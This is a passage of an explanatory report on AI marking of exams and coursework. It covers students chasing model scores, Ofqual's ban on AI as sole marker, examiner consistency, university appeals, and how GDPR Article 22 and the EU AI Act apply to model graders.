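Many students already get provisional scores from models on their own. Corsi and colleagues write that students routinely ask models to estimate the quality of their essays, and they cite a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. Kay and colleagues advise against relying on these estimates and suggest that students compare their work with the marking criteria themselves, or exchange feedback with other students in a structured exercise.

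A score that students see before the deadline also affects what they write. According to OPRAISE, the models gave higher marks to essays with greater length, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, but these features made almost no difference to the human marks. A student who revises until the model's score goes up may therefore produce a longer essay that the human marker rates no higher.

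Having a model rewrite the essay would probably raise the score even more. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 twelfth-grade essays and then graded them, giving 19 full marks. The same grader gave students' essays an average of 18.2 out of 27, and no student's essay received full marks from both human raters. No one marked the generated essays by hand, so those essays may have been very good. But a student who used the score as a guide would learn that the surest way to raise it is to have the model write the essay.

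*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a class on generative AI where students could see the grading prompt and test their answers on GPT-4 up to 80 times per assignment. The scores they achieved determined their final grades. This rewards persistence, and students may learn from each attempt, but it can also reward luck. If a grader's marks for the same text vary by about two points, as GPT-5.1 Instant's overall marks did in the bioscience study, the best of 80 identical submissions would score about five points above the average. A course could limit this by having a person mark the last version, or by averaging several runs on it.

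Some students in OPRAISE's discussion groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. In Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'*, Jisc says students in its pilots value feedback from academics. Yet participants in the OPRAISE groups found it hard to tell whether a person or a model had written feedback when both versions were the same length. Students seem to object partly because they want someone to have read their work, and better feedback from a model would not resolve that concern.

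When a university shows students a provisional score, they also see any correction a human makes. A weak student whose score drops from 66 to 50 may well appeal, even though she never earned the extra 16 marks. Giving comments without a number would avoid this. If the university wants to show a number, it could give a range based on the model's errors in that course. In the bioscience study, such a range would often have covered two or three degree classes, so students could at least have seen how unreliable the score was.

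## England: a human marker required, and what counts as academic judgement

The schools in the Double Marker pilot could let a model decide most marks because mock exams don't count towards a GCSE. In the real exams, England's regulator, Ofqual, requires a human to judge the work. Universities mark their own exams outside Ofqual's rules, but they have another reason to keep a human marker, because a student who complains about a mark usually cannot dispute an academic's judgement but may be able to dispute a model's score.

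### What the rule covers

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all the exam boards and other awarding organisations it regulates, telling them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) later explained that marking decisions require a human judgement and that a model's bias, inaccuracy or lack of transparency could make marks unfair.

The rule rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Gateway, an awarding organisation, also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark.

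The rule does not apply to some automatic marking, because the 2024 policy does not count software as AI if human experts fix the marking rules in advance and the software cannot go beyond them. The policy therefore allows a program to give a mark for the date 1066, but it does not allow a language model to decide alone whether a paraphrase earns the mark.

A model may also check human marking. Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that AI could help detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to the Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). If one examiner's marks for the river question fell below the model's on 40 answers in a row, a senior examiner could read some of those answers to find out whether the examiner's marks or the model's were wrong. A model that scores every answer could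 reveal a drift in marking sooner than occasional seeds could.

Ofqual replaced its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026. The new summary puts more emphasis on efficiency, innovation and growth. But Ofqual says its regulatory approach is unchanged, according to the announcement relayed in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, so the ban on AI as sole marker appears to stand.

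### Does approving a model's score count as marking?

Suppose a model gives Ines four marks for her river answer, and an examiner clicks "approve" after three seconds without applying the rubric. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, cites a legal argument that the AI is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decision without scrutiny. Under that argument and Ofqual's definition of an assessor, the click does not satisfy the rule.

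A more careful human check of the model's mark is harder to classify. Williamson says the rule covers AI as a "sole or primary marker", which is broader than the 2024 policy's wording. A model that gives the first mark is arguably the primary marker even if a human then reads the answer.

Awarding organisations are more permissive about work that schools and colleges mark. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* and City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* both let assessors use AI if they review every submission and remain accountable for the marks. City & Guilds requires them to review each submission in full. An assessor who followed this guidance would read Ines's answer and decide for herself whether the half-sentence earns a fifth mark.

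The table applies the rule to the main ways of dividing the work. The verdicts are an interpretation of Ofqual's wording, not Ofqual rulings.

| Division of labour | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A human marks every answer and a model looks for odd patterns | Yes | Ofqual encourages this use |
| A human and a model mark separately, and large gaps go to a second human | Yes, if a human's mark counts | The model only triggers a review |
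| A human reads every answer with the model's score in view | Probably | A person applies the rubric, but the model may be the "primary" marker |
| A human approves the model's scores without reading the answers | Probably not | No person judges the work |
| Humans mark flagged answers and the rest keep the model's score | No | The model is the sole marker of the rest |
| A model marks every answer and humans audit a sample | No | The model is the sole marker of the unread answers |

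Coverage must therefore be zero in England, meaning that no answer can be marked by a model alone. An English exam board could not use the New Zealand or Texas approach, however well it chose which answers to send to human markers.

Ofqual's wording is unclear about papers with several questions. It sometimes refers to AI as the sole marker of a student's work and sometimes as the sole means of determining a student's mark. If a model alone marked one of Ines's ten answers, a board could argue that humans still determined most of her total. The definition of an assessor counts against that argument, because no person would have marked that answer.

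Williamson also sees a fairness problem in sending only flagged answers to humans, because the two groups of candidates would in practice face slightly different criteria. In New Zealand, for instance, the model was slightly harsher than human markers on average, so a script tended to gain a little from going to a human. A board could correct that average difference, but not a difference in what the model and the humans give marks for.

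### Why Ofqual wants a person responsible

Williamson's paper reviews research and principles and draws on discussions with technology experts, academics and awarding organisations, but it doesn't test any models. She concludes that there is no general case for AI marking in high-stakes exams, and that a board would need evidence for its own candidates and types of question. Such evidence is expensive in England because boards write new questions for each exam and rarely trial them first. Evidence is easier to reuse when a test sets much the same task every year.

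Much of the research she cites used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to how accurately current models mark. The GCSE study by Fox, Samra and Jung, in which the best models matched examiners well, is closer to what she asks for. But she does not think agreement with human marks is enough, because a model can predict a mark without rewarding the same qualities as the examiner.

Bauckham gave MPs three reasons for keeping human markers. The first, that AI still makes mistakes, is the least likely to remain convincing, because examiners make mistakes too and models are improving.

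His second reason is that a student should be able to ask why an examiner gave a particular mark. A model can write a fluent explanation, but Williamson cites research showing that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the score. Ofqual also requires boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. A board using an opaque model would find it hard to show that the second half of Ines's answer had counted. It could delete the second half of a thousand answers and see whether the scores changed, but that would test the model in general and would not explain her mark.

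Human examiners cannot fully explain their thinking either, and some philosophers accuse critics of AI of a double standard. Williamson sets out the reply that examiners work within an institution that trains them, monitors them and lets others review their marks, so the process does not depend on each examiner understanding their own mind. This reply has some force, but a board could apply many of the same checks to a model, including seeds and human reviews.

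Bauckham's third reason is the right to challenge a grade and have a different human look at the work. He asked whether, if that human found that the model had wrongly withheld a mark, all the other candidates' marks would be wrong too. Some might be, since a model could repeat the error on similar answers. That consistency could also help an exam board, which could search for every answer with the same wording and correct them all. The board has no such way to find the other answers that a tired examiner misjudged.

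Public trust is a separate argument. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, writes that even a technically perfect system would fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible for errors. Better accuracy alone would therefore not be enough to change the rule. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that students tend to oppose AI marking strongly in surveys, but that the questions leave out important details, such as whether a human would be involved at any stage, so opinion may be less fixed than the answers suggest.

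### How consistent human examiners are

Under the rules, an examiner can decide a mark alone, usually with no second marker, but a model cannot, even if it marks more accurately. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for wider use of AI, noting that human markers suffer from fatigue, inconsistency and drift. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, describes a project in which AI reached more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of answers and referred less certain ones to humans. It does not give the type of question or the rate at which two humans would agree, so the figure does not show that the AI marked better than people.

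Ofqual's own measurements are better evidence of human inconsistency. Ofqual used examiners' marks on seeds to estimate how often a candidate would receive the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would give. Tes' *Markers disagree with 'correct' grades on half of English literature exam papers* reports the averages from the 2016 study:

| Subject | Average chance of the definitive grade |
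|---|---|
| French | About 95% |
| Physics | About 85% |
| English literature | Just over 50% |

These figures are for a single exam paper, not a whole qualification. Dickens also explains, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds*, that they depend on both the test's design and the marking. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose examiners' totals for a paper are normally distributed around the definitive total, with a typical error of three marks, and candidates are spread evenly across each grade.

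| Candidate's definitive total | Grade 10 marks wide | Grade 5 marks wide |
|---|---|---|
| One mark above the lower boundary | 63% | 54% |
| In the middle of the grade | 90% | 60% |
| Average across the grade | 76% | 55% |

The examiners are equally accurate in both columns. When grades are wide, a candidate in the middle of a grade is fairly likely to receive the definitive grade, but that chance falls sharply near a boundary. Narrow grades put every candidate near a boundary, so a low figure for a subject can reflect narrow grades as well as inconsistent marking.

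Rhead and colleagues updated the study in 2018 with marks from the 2017 exams and estimated the chances for whole qualifications. Sherwood, in *Exam marking consistency*, complains that Ofqual has published these results only once, for 14 subjects. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* takes its headline from the same study but goes too far in two ways. It describes the research as if two examiners had marked a large number of whole exams, but Ofqual estimated the grades statistically from marks on seeds. It also treats every grade other than the definitive one as wrong, although more than one mark can be defensible.

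Even on a more cautious reading, the results are in some tension with Ofqual's requirement that boards apply their criteria consistently, whoever does the marking. Reviews after results cannot settle how often grades would differ, because they cover only the few marks that schools choose to challenge and correct only errors. In summer 2025, schools asked for reviews of 404,845 of almost 15 million GCSE component marks, or 2.7% (Tes, 2025).

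### Judging a model against one examiner

Suppose a model always gave the definitive marks on an English literature paper. Its grades would match those of one ordinary examiner only a little more than half the time, so researchers who compared the two might reject a perfect model. A model that had learned to copy that examiner's habits would match more often, even though its marks would be less accurate. In French, where examiners nearly always reach the definitive grade, the same low agreement would point to a fault in the model.

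Researchers can allow for the examiner's inconsistency if they know its size. When the examiner's and the model's errors are independent and neither is harsher on average, the typical errors combine as follows:

gap between model and examiner² = examiner's error² + model's error²

If the model's totals typically differ from the examiner's by five marks, and the examiner's typically differ from the definitive totals by three, then the model's typically differ from the definitive totals by √(25 − 9) = 4 marks. The model is therefore less accurate than the examiner, but by one mark rather than two. For comparison, two examiners with typical errors of three marks would differ from each other by about 4.2. The calculation fails for a model trained on that examiner's marks, because it may share the examiner's errors.

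Errors of the same size can also have different effects. If a single model undervalues short, plain sentences, it may lower Ines's marks on all ten answers, and those of every other candidate who writes that way. Williamson cites an argument that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias because random error favours nobody. She also cites a study in which the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores varied by ethnic group.

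Matching a human's typical error would therefore not be enough for a model to replace an examiner fairly. A board would have to compare the model's marks with definitive marks, or with those of several examiners marking blind, and check whether the model's errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of student.

### University complaints and academic judgement

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from university students in England and Wales. Wonkhe explains that the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The courts have also refused to decide what mark or degree class a student deserves.

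The protection covers only some of an academic's decisions. The OIA's definition, quoted by Wonkhe, limits academic judgement to matters where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". The OIA can still examine the facts of a case and the fairness of the procedure. Wonkhe argued in October 2026 that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If no expert formed a view of the work, the university may have no academic judgement to protect.

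This is a prediction about how the OIA would apply its rules. The nearest case Wonkhe describes does not settle it, because nobody in that case argued that a model could properly have given the mark. A business student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked than to an AI detection tool's result.

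Suppose a student named Daniel receives 58 for an essay, two marks short of an upper second. If a lecturer marked it without help, Daniel cannot win a complaint by arguing that it deserved 62. He could still complain that the lecturer used the wrong rubric or that the university lost two of his pages, because those are matters of fact and procedure.

If the lecturer confirmed a model's score of 58, the outcome would probably depend on what she did before confirming it. If she had read the essay and reached her own view, the judgement would be hers even though it matched the model's score. But if the marking software recorded that she approved 40 essays in ten minutes, Daniel could argue that she had formed no view at all. That record would be much better evidence than an estimate from a detection tool.

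Even a lecturer who reads the essay may defer to the mark she is shown. In an experiment described by Wonkhe, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When that mark was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they believed the wrong mark came from AI rather than a colleague. Such deference would not by itself remove the legal protection, but it gives students like Daniel a reason to ask how the university designed its checks.

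If nobody read the essay, the university would have a much weaker claim that the mark was an academic judgement. It could reply that academics wrote the rubric and tested the model. That would be a good answer for a multiple-choice test, where academics exercise their judgement in writing the questions and the answer key, and a machine only reads the boxes. But a rubric does not settle in advance how good an essay's argument is, so somebody or something must still judge that during marking. Daniel might also have separate rights under data-protection law.

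Winning that point would not give Daniel his 62. The OIA would still have no expert opinion to base a new mark on, so the natural remedy would be for an academic to mark the essay. A university could offer this in its own appeals process before a complaint reached the OIA, with the model's score hidden from the marker. The university would then be defending an academic's judgement again, and each appeal would require one human reading. Students who never appealed would keep a mark that no academic had judged.

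## European law: when a provisional score counts as a decision

The European Union has no equivalent of Ofqual's rule that a human must mark an exam. Member states run their own exams, but two general EU laws limit how they can use a model grader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements, most of which apply from December 2027, for AI systems that evaluate students. An exam board can't avoid either law just by calling the model's score provisional.

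### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The privacy think tank FPF (2022) traces the idea to a French law of the late 1970s. Article 22 applies to exams because a candidate's written answers are personal data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Nowak* in 2017.

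The article gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, which sounds as if a candidate must object first. But the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. A company that sells a language test might rely on this, but it would have to explain why people could not mark the answers.
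- The person has given explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a pupil who needs the exam for a school-leaving certificate is hardly free to refuse. The argument would be better if every candidate could choose human marking at no disadvantage.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the people affected. This is the most natural basis for a state exam, but the authorising law must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, which include accuracy.

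School exams raise a further difficulty because Recital 71, in the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles, states that solely automated decisions "should not concern a child". Courts take guidance from recitals but are not bound by them as they are by articles, so a law that let a model alone mark 15-year-olds' exams could be challenged but would not necessarily be invalid.

Even when an exception applies, the candidate must at least be able to get human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The GDPR generally requires organisations to act on such requests free of charge. If candidates could reach a human only by requesting a rescore, a fee like the $50 Texas charges for unsuccessful requests would probably be unlawful in the EU.

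Candidates can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, the CJEU clarified this right in a case described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A board that marked by model alone would therefore have to give Ines more than the model's name and a copy of the rubric.

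### Why a credit score was a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

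The CJEU applied the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the second condition was met. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, the court treated producing it as a decision in itself.

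The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### From a credit score to an exam mark

No court or data-protection authority appears to have applied this reasoning to exam marking, so what follows is an inference. Regulators have already extended it beyond the SCHUFA case. The Hamburg data-protection authority's 2023 press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications*, calls the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions in general. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports 2025 decisions from Austria and Hamburg, but these concern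 credit and finance.

Suppose Ines takes her exam in an EU country, a model gives her 39 marks, and a teacher confirms the fail. If teachers confirm the model's results in almost all cases, its score has much the same role as SCHUFA's credit score. Calling the score provisional does not change this, since a bank was also free to ignore the credit score. If a human instead marks the script without seeing the model's score, and the human's mark replaces it, the provisional score has no significant effect on her and is not a decision.

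The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker when a school runs the model itself. The court's argument about a gap in protection depended on one company scoring a person and a separate bank using the score. A board that buys scores from an outside company is in a similar position to the bank. A school that marks in-house both produces the score and awards the grade, so a candidate knows whom to ask about the grade. But the school could still breach Article 22, because a grade that a teacher approves without considering the candidate's answer may itself be a solely automated decision.

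Teachers may confirm most of the model's scores because they rely on it, or because they mark the answers properly and agree with it. A school could judge which is more likely by comparing its confirmation rate with the results of blind marking. Suppose teachers who mark 1,000 answers blind differ from the model on 200, while teachers who see the model's draft scores for 1,000 similar answers change only 20. That is about 180 fewer disagreements than expected, which suggests that the teachers who saw the drafts relied on them. If the blind markers had differed on only 30 answers, changing 20 would look much more like independent judgement.

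Some of the 180 may be harmless, because a teacher who would have given Ines five marks can reasonably accept four. For clearer evidence, the school could plant 50 indefensible draft scores among the real ones, such as a zero for a complete answer, and, before releasing results, correct any the teachers missed. Teachers who catch 48 are evidently reading the answers, while those who catch ten are mostly leaving the decision to the model. No court has prescribed such a test, but its results would help a court judge how strongly the teachers draw on the score.

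It is also unclear whether each mark counts as a decision, or only the final grade does. If the model marks one question and humans mark the other nine, the total does not rest solely on automated processing. But Ines is on 39, so the model's mark can determine whether she passes. The SCHUFA reasoning could extend to that mark, but a court might well look at the whole exam instead.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

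Article 22 does not define how much a human must do. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, also states that a human must intervene with real authority and that a purely formal confirmation is not enough.

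In exam marking, the relevant data would include the candidate's original answer as well as the rubric. A teacher who sees only the model's summary of Ines's answer cannot judge whether her half-sentence explains a second cause. An assistant also lacks real authority if the school lets him approve marks but not change them.

Investigators can check whether a human was involved in a decision. In one of the Austrian cases, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen, the data-protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. Records from the marking software could provide similar evidence, as in Daniel's university complaint, although a short reading time proves little when the answer is a single word.

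### Why a draft score makes a grader high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to systems that contribute to a final grade, including those that only propose one. A system stays on the list even if a human must approve its score. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines will not be binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

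The high-risk category does not cover feedback that only helps students learn. A practice test is outside it unless the teacher later uses the result in deciding a grade. A chatbot also does not become high-risk just because a student chooses to ask it about her draft essay.

A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, detects unusual patterns in human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The table applies these exceptions to exam tools. The first four conclusions follow the European Commission's draft closely, and the last two are inferences from it.

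| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | No | Improves finished human work |
| Flags a teacher's unusual marks for human review | No | Compares them with earlier marking |
| Proposes a mark that a teacher then decides on | Yes | Evaluates the individual answer |
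| Marks after a human, to trigger a second reading | Probably | Makes its own evaluation |
| Transcribes handwriting for a model grader | Probably | Forms part of the grading system |

"Preparatory" therefore has a narrow meaning. Software that finds the relevant rubric page for an examiner is preparatory, but software that suggests four marks for Ines's answer is not. A board can't avoid the rules by splitting a grader into parts, because the draft guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. A model that estimates confidence and routes answers would normally belong to the same system as the grader.

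The exceptions also no longer apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. According to the draft guidelines, education systems on the list will often do this. Tools that check examiners could also lose their exemption this way. A tool that flags 40 unusual marks for review can be exempt, but one that rates the examiner who gave them would probably be profiling that examiner.

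Annex III also lists systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests, which may cover detectors for injected instructions. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page excludes a plagiarism checker for homework, partly because students did the work unsupervised and partly because the checker doesn't monitor them live. A detector that scans exam answers afterwards doesn't monitor students live either, but they were supervised. It is therefore unclear whether the detector is covered on its own, although it would probably count as part of any grader whose answers it routes.

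A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before releasing the system and must register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, simplified the registration but kept both duties.

### Oversight and the habit of agreeing

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In draft marking, for example, a displayed score may pull the marker's own mark towards it.

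Under Article 26, the school or board using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell candidates that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A training slide warning about automation bias would be weak evidence of effective oversight. Testing markers with planted errors would provide better evidence, because it would show whether they still notice a wrong draft at the end of a long day.

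A university that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to mark its finals may also become a provider under Article 25 and take on heavier duties. Buying a purpose-built grader would leave most of those duties with the vendor.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and how independently it acts. It doesn't require a human to read every answer, so people might oversee a grader by auditing samples and suspending it when errors rise. But such oversight would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects each candidate individually. A well-audited grader could therefore comply with the AI Act and still need a legal exception before it could decide anyone's grade alone.

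Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that partly overlaps with the GDPR's. It covers a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output if the person affected believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision, so a teacher who properly reviewed the model's draft might still have to explain what part the draft played in Ines's fail.

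### When the AI Act's duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on classification and the duties of providers and users now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include exam grading. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that date and reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

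Graders in use before the rules take effect do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. But the 2024 text of the Act gave systems intended for public authorities only until August 2030 to comply. Replacing a grader's language model would probably be a significant change. It is less clear whether retraining the same model before each exam, as NZQA plans to do in New Zealand, would be one.

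The delay does not affect the GDPR. An exam board that lets a model decide grades in 2026 already has to comply with Article 22.

### Four ways to divide the marking

For an exam that counts towards a qualification, all four arrangements below would use a high-risk system under the AI Act, but they differ under Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Arrangement | Does Article 22 apply? | How settled is this? |
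|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Yes | Clear from the text if the grade has significant effects |
| Humans mark only scripts near a boundary | Yes, for the scripts no human marks | Strong inference |
| A human confirms every draft | Only if the confirmation is a formality | The principle is fairly clear, but not how much scrutiny is enough |
| A human steps in only on appeal | Yes | Follows from how the article is built |

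In the second arrangement, human marking protects only the candidates who receive it. If an EU country copied New Zealand's 2026 routing, about 70% of scripts would keep the model's score. As with academic judgement, having people write the rubric would not help the board much, because nobody would have considered what a particular candidate wrote. A clear pass could also count as a decision, since a qualification has legal effects, although a candidate who passes is unlikely to complain.

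Having humans mark exams near the pass line could still help a state justify a law that authorised automatic marking. According to the CJEU, such a law must require measures that minimise the risk of errors, and human marking near the pass line reduces the errors most likely to change a result.

A right to appeal is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits. It doesn't make other automated decisions lawful, since otherwise any organisation could automate its decisions by opening an appeals office. Suppose a board publishes the model's scores as provisional and makes them final after two weeks unless a candidate asks for a human to review their score. Candidates who don't ask still receive a grade that no human considered, and their silence is not explicit consent.

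Confirming every draft is the only one of the four that can avoid the prohibition for every candidate without a special law or consent. This works only if the reviewers read the answers, which takes much of the time the model was meant to save.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a more permissive rule. A significant decision counts as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which an essay about a candidate's own life might contain.

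Under data-protection law, a British university could therefore let a model decide grades more easily than a French one, provided students could reach a human afterwards. For GCSEs and A levels the change makes little difference, because Ofqual's separate rule still requires a human marker.
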